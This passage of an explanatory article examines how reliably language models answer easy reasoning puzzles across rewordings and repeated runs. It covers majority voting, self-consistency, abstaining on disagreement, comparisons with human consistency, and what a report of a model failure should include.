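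| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If the rewrites had been as easy for GPT-5.4-mini as the base questions, and its errors independent, it would have answered all five versions correctly in about 95% of families. It did so in only 60%, so the rewrites must have been harder. GPT-5.4-mini had the most difficulty with the contrapositive, getting both it and the base question right in only 72% of families, compared with 99% for the passive version. Random sampling can't have contributed much, because Gu and Chen set the temperature to zero for every model except o4-mini, which does not accept the setting.

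High reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency by 25 points but left GPT-5.4's unchanged overall. GPT-5.4 rose from 50% to 94% on stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". On those it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong. Some may have been defensible. In everyday speech, "all the cups are blue" implies that some cups are blue, but in modern logic it does not, because there might be no cups. If the questions relied on such inferences, longer reasoning could have made the model more careful rather than less logical. Either way, reasoning does not help with every kind of text question. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

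Gu and Chen checked the questions by hand but did not test them on people. One question negates the statement that cats are mammals three times, and many readers would have to stop to work out the answer. A failure on that question is less surprising than one on the neon sign, so the two tests' family scores are not comparable. Gu and Chen also ran the tests in April 2026, so the models they tested are older than most of those at the top of Google's ranking.

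### Separating breadth from reliability

Humanity's First Exam can rank models by reliability alone because almost all of them solve almost every family at least once. On harder tests, models also differ in how many questions they can solve at all. Faghih and colleagues measure both with what they call an *accessibility profile*. A question's accessibility, A, is the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. The question is "reliable" if A is 1, "absent" if A is 0 and "brittle" if A is anything in between. Two averages over all the questions summarise the profile:

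Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@k and Reliable@k are pass@k and pass^k with randomly chosen wordings in place of repeated runs. For k = 2, they add up to 1 − (1 − A)² + A² = 2A for each question, where A is the question's accessibility. So if two models have the same average accessibility, the one with the higher Access@2 has a Reliable@2 that is lower by the same amount. For larger k the trade-off is not exact, but it is common. In 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other, one model scored higher on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5.

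In a test of choosing and using software tools, for example, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal average scores, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5. GPT-5.4-Mini would be the better choice for a program that has to work every time. Qwen-3 1.7B would be better if a user could recognise a correct result and rephrase a request that failed.

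Under greedy decoding too, the models' correctness differed more often between wordings of a question (in up to 16.4% of cases) than between reruns of the same wording (at most 4.9%). In their experiment with random sampling, Faghih and colleagues compared five answers to one wording with one answer to each of five wordings. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, varying the wording significantly raised the chance that at least one answer was correct, by up to 9.7 points, and significantly lowered the chance that all five were, by up to 11.3 points. Sixteen runs of a single prompt would therefore probably be an easier test than Google's four runs of each of four variants.

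Reasoning had mixed effects here too. Switching it on in the Qwen3 models lowered their average accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by only 3 points. But 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% became less so, and the share that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. The Qwen3 models are older than those leading Google's ranking, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra would respond to a change of setting.

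## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All five cases use questions that look easy, but the tests differ in what the testers changed, how often they repeated each prompt and which models they used.

| Case | What changed | Runs per prompt | Models | Errors | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated tic-tac-toe | An empty board turns 90 degrees, with no effect on the game | One conversation, worded differently by different testers | About a dozen, January 2025 to January 2026 | Unknown | None |
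| Alice's siblings | The numbers of brothers and sisters | At least 30 for the main models | Dozens, 2023 to mid-2025 | Often stable on one version and absent on another | None |
| Altered riddles | A few words, so that the answer becomes obvious | One in the two main studies, ten in a third | 9 to 11 per study | Unknown | 100 people in the third study |
| Car-wash question | The distance, or whether the trip requires the car | Ten in Opper's test, seven on the 100 matched pairs | 53 and 10, up to mid-2026 | Stable in 33 of Opper's 53 models, mixed in 15 | 10,000 people, once each |
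| Humanity's First Exam | Wording, objects or layout, with the same logic | Six | 18, up to November 2026 | Rare in the best models | Human raters, once per seed |

In tests that repeated the same prompt, many of the mistakes came from prompts that a model nearly always got wrong. Opper ran the car-wash question ten times on each model. The 33 models that always chose "walk" gave 330 of the 424 wrong answers, and the 15 models with mixed answers gave the other 94, or 22%.

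The rows cover different generations of models, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the puzzle from the effect of the model. Most of the puzzles became tests because some model had failed them, so none of the rows shows how often chatbots fail ordinary questions.

### What a majority vote can fix

Someone who gets conflicting answers can ask several times and take the most common one. With five runs and only two possible answers, the vote is right if at least three runs are right. If the success rate is p, the chance of that is

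10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A success rate of 70% becomes 84%, but a success rate of 40% becomes 32%. More runs push the result further in the same direction:

| Success rate in one run | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | nearly 0% |

Voting therefore makes a model that is usually right almost always right, but it also turns the mixed answers of a model that is usually wrong into a consistent error. Opper's 15 models with mixed answers averaged 3.7 correct runs out of ten, so voting would probably have hurt more of them than it helped.

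Voting works better when a question has many possible wrong answers. If 40% of runs are right and no single wrong answer appears in more than 15%, a large vote will almost always be right. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google used this in 2022 in a method called *self-consistency*, in which a model writes out several solutions to a problem and a program returns the most frequent final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points because the errors mostly differed between runs. Neither the Alice puzzle nor the car-wash question has this advantage, because most mistakes on the first give the same wrong number and the second has only one wrong answer.

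On harder questions, voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on many of them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. Voting raised the average accuracy of one, Qwen2.5-7B, from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. The average still rose because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting lowered accuracy by 47 points on one question and raised it by as much as 66 points on a few others.

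Bahuguna also checked whether the model's confidence could identify the runs whose answers differed from the majority's. In a typical run of this kind, the log-odds for the chosen letter over the next best were at least 20, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. As in the forking experiments, high confidence at the end of a reply doesn't show that another run would give the same answer.

For stronger models, the best evidence comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested models on US law-school admission questions. On 77 questions from an official test, GPT-5 scored 97.4% with or without a vote across five runs, because it repeated its few errors in every run. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting raised its score from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper calls this gain negligible, but the vote corrected 18 of about 28 errors and introduced none, which is a substantial improvement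 for anyone who needs the right answer every time. Most of those errors were therefore occasional slips, although the paper describes the wrong answers as typically the same in all five runs.

### When agreement is misleading

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each participant ran every assigned question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was wrong 36% of the time on the same questions, even though the two models had similar overall accuracy.

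GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and these graduate-level science questions are much harder than the puzzles in the five cases. A high rate of confident mistakes on them doesn't imply the same rate on riddles. But the problem may not disappear as models grow. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that repeated identical errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

One explanation for failed votes is that the voters' errors are not independent. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) traces majority voting to the Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result which states that if each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, however, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong too. For example, if every run has a 40% chance of being right on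 a two-way question, the vote will usually be wrong even if the runs are independent.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers can be explained by a model's preference for some wrong answers over others. They estimated these preferences for each question, simulated independent draws from them, and compared the simulated votes with held-out real votes. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all the agreement. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on competition maths problems. The gap for GPT-4.1 may come from how the data were collected, because the participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, which could have shifted the model's preferences from one set of votes to another.

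Asking several different models does not reliably solve the problem, because they can be biased toward the same answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and voting can't identify which minority answer is correct. A program can try to overrule the vote by having a model check the candidate answers or reason further. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the wrong answers this corrects separately from the right answers it makes wrong. It also found that choosing among existing answers often fails because none of them is right.

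### Declining to answer when runs disagree

Disagreement can also be a warning. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked mostly small open models each multiple-choice question ten times, and classed a model as "SURE" of a question if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. The table shows how some of the models would do if they answered only the questions they were SURE of. The first four rows are for a general-knowledge test and the last two for a medical exam.

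| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Consistently wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 59% | 53% | 81% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 43% | 11% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 83% | 96% | 84% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 82% | 87% | 88% | 10% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 0.7 | 70% | 60% | 79% | 13% |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.3 | 37% | 75% | 34% | 49% |

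The rule improves accuracy by declining to answer some questions. Bio-Medical Llama gains 9 points but declines 40% of the exam, including 25% on which its most common answer was correct. The rule also can't catch stable errors, which are counted in the last column. BioMistral does slightly worse on the questions it is "SURE" of than on the exam as a whole, so agreement among its answers doesn't indicate that they are correct.

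Lowering the temperature makes the rule less useful. At a temperature of 0.3, Qwen consistently gives a wrong answer to 15% of the questions, compared with 10% at 1.0. A company that sets a low temperature to make its chatbot look consistent may therefore be hiding variation that could help users spot wrong answers.

On a question with two possible answers, such as the car-wash question, a model with a 70% success rate would pass the nine-out-of-ten rule with the right answer 15% of the time and with the wrong answer only about once in 7,000 attempts. Otherwise it would decline to answer. A model with a 10% success rate would pass with the wrong answer 74% of the time. The rule therefore protects users when a model's answers are mixed, but not when it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. It also requires ten answers per question, although a program can stop early once nine matching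 answers are no longer possible.

### How consistent are people?

None of the tests in the table, including Opper's survey, measured whether a person would give the same answer twice. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) provides some evidence from similar questions. In that study, 142 people and 46 models chose between two completions of short everyday scenarios. In one scenario, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, since it isn't on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer".

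The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), were right more often than people, who averaged 71%. Many of the other models had trouble with the same kinds of question as people. For Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, the correlation between its accuracy and human accuracy across question types was 0.89.

Irrelevant details also affected people's answers. 79% correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. The difference is nearly as large as GPT-4's swing between two versions of the Alice puzzle, and guessing can't explain a score so far below 50%. Ambiguity might explain part of it, because a reader could imagine that the stew hadn't been cooked yet.

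Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group to find out whether such mistakes were just lapses of attention. Later in the session, they repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People's scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and those who got a question wrong the first time had about 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong again. Many people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. This suggests that individuals' errors are partly stable and partly random.

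The evidence is fairly rough. Neither figure gives the share of mistakes that people repeated. The paper gives the size of the second group as 70 in some places and 49 in another. If the researchers repeated only the questions people had got wrong, how they compared first-time mistakes with first-time successes is unclear. People can also remember their earlier answers, so the retest may make them look more consistent than they would be if they worked out each answer afresh.

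Studdiford and Lupyan did not measure how much the models' answers varied between runs. They used the scores of the possible answers for open models and replies at temperature zero for closed ones. Their study therefore supports the claim that people and models make similar errors, but not the claim that they are equally consistent.

### Missing ability or unreliable ability

Critics such as Smith argue that a model that fails a trivial variant was never reasoning. Others reply that a correct run shows the ability exists, even if the model uses it unreliably. This reply relies on a distinction from psychology between *competence*, what a person or system can do, and *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion.

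A model that only matches questions to familiar text should usually fail when a small change makes the familiar answer wrong. The altered riddles fit this prediction best, because models did worse on altered versions of riddles they could recite.

If a model has the ability but applies it unreliably, the same prompt should produce both right and wrong answers, and the right ones should include a sound reason. GPT-5 fits this pattern on the car-wash question, since it gave the right reason in its correct replies and overlooked it in its wrong ones. A reminder that adds no facts should also help such a model, and a general reminder did help DeepSeek V4 Pro on the related test of impossible requests.

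The other cases are harder to assign to one side. GPT-4's inconsistent answers to the Alice puzzle suggest that it had not learned the general rule, yet most models could count the girls in Alice's family. GPT-5 similarly stated the key step of the tic-tac-toe proof but drew the wrong conclusion. Humanity's First Exam leaves the question open, because a single lucky answer may be enough to count a family of puzzles as solved.

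The main objection to treating one correct run as proof of ability is that the model may have been lucky. Sonar, for example, answered "drive" but justified it poorly. A high selectivity score is better evidence because it requires the right answer both when the car is needed and when it isn't.

Inferring from a model's failure that it doesn't reason has a different weakness, which is that people would fail the same test. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier research in which people who could state the rule for even numbers still often mistook 798 for an odd number. They argue that if sensitivity to irrelevant content proves that models don't reason, it proves the same about people. A critic could answer that people can recognise the mistake on reflection, and Studdiford and Lupyan agree. Some models can do this too, but those in the Alice study usually couldn't.

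They think that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday questions, and that this often works well. To test this in models, they examined *attention heads*, the components that carry information between parts of a text. Some heads in Gemma 4 12B responded mainly to a scenario's structure, such as whether something was north or south of Ali. Others responded mainly to details that should not matter, such as whether it was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the second kind reduced the model's resemblance to people much more than switching off the first.

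This is good evidence about why that model makes human-like errors. It is less informative about why models answer correctly, because the effect on accuracy was much weaker. The strongest models in the study resembled people less and made fewer mistakes, and the researchers could not inspect the closed ones.

The success rate matters more than this dispute to someone deciding whether to use a model. Kelly and colleagues point out that automated and critical work requires confidence that a model will complete the task every time. The dispute matters more when choosing a remedy, because repeated runs or a reminder can help a model apply an ability more reliably but can't give it an ability it lacks.

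### What a report of a failure should state

A screenshot of one wrong reply shows that a model can fail, but not how often or why. A useful report of such a failure should include:

- the exact prompt, including earlier messages and any instructions;
- the model's full name and the settings, such as reasoning level, memory and web search;
- the date;
- the number of runs, each in a new conversation;
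- all the answers, including the correct ones;
- the results of a control version;
- how the tester found or chose the puzzle.

Rewording a prompt can change how often a model succeeds, even when the task stays the same. In *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) studied programming and hacking tasks that two reasoning models solved only some of the time. The models wrote 30 versions of each task with a different story or design but the same solution, and experts removed any that were not equivalent. With 50 runs per version, success rates varied across versions by more than chance could explain in all four combinations of model and task. In a further test, some versions of a programming task had higher success rates without help than others had with a step-by-step guide.

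Missing details can be impossible to recover later. The participants in Ding's study did not record the exact model versions or when they ran them, so Ding had to check the main result by repeating part of the experiment on just 48 questions with a recorded version. The date can matter even when the model's name stays the same, as Claude Opus 5's sudden drop on the impossible engineering problems showed. Users of consumer chatbots can at least record the name on the screen and which features were on.

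Publishing all the answers, as Opper did, lets readers check the marking and the models' reasons. A control question shows what kind of failure it is. For the car-wash question, the control could be the trip to collect a gift card. For an altered riddle, it could be a version with the same logic but unfamiliar wording. Readers also need to know how many other puzzles the tester tried. If someone tries 50 puzzles and publishes only the one that a model failed, the failure is real, but readers won't know that the model passed the other 49.

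A report doesn't have to be long to cover all this. Here is an invented example:

> On 5 December 2026, a tester sent the question below to Model X, version 2.1, in 20 new conversations at the default reasoning level, with memory and web search off. The model gave the correct answer, "drive", 7 times (35%, 95% interval 18–57%) and answered "walk" the other 13 times. When the errand was to collect a gift card, it correctly answered "walk" in 19 of 20 new conversations. The tester chose the question because a widely shared post showed other chatbots failing it, and tried no other puzzles. All 40 replies are attached.
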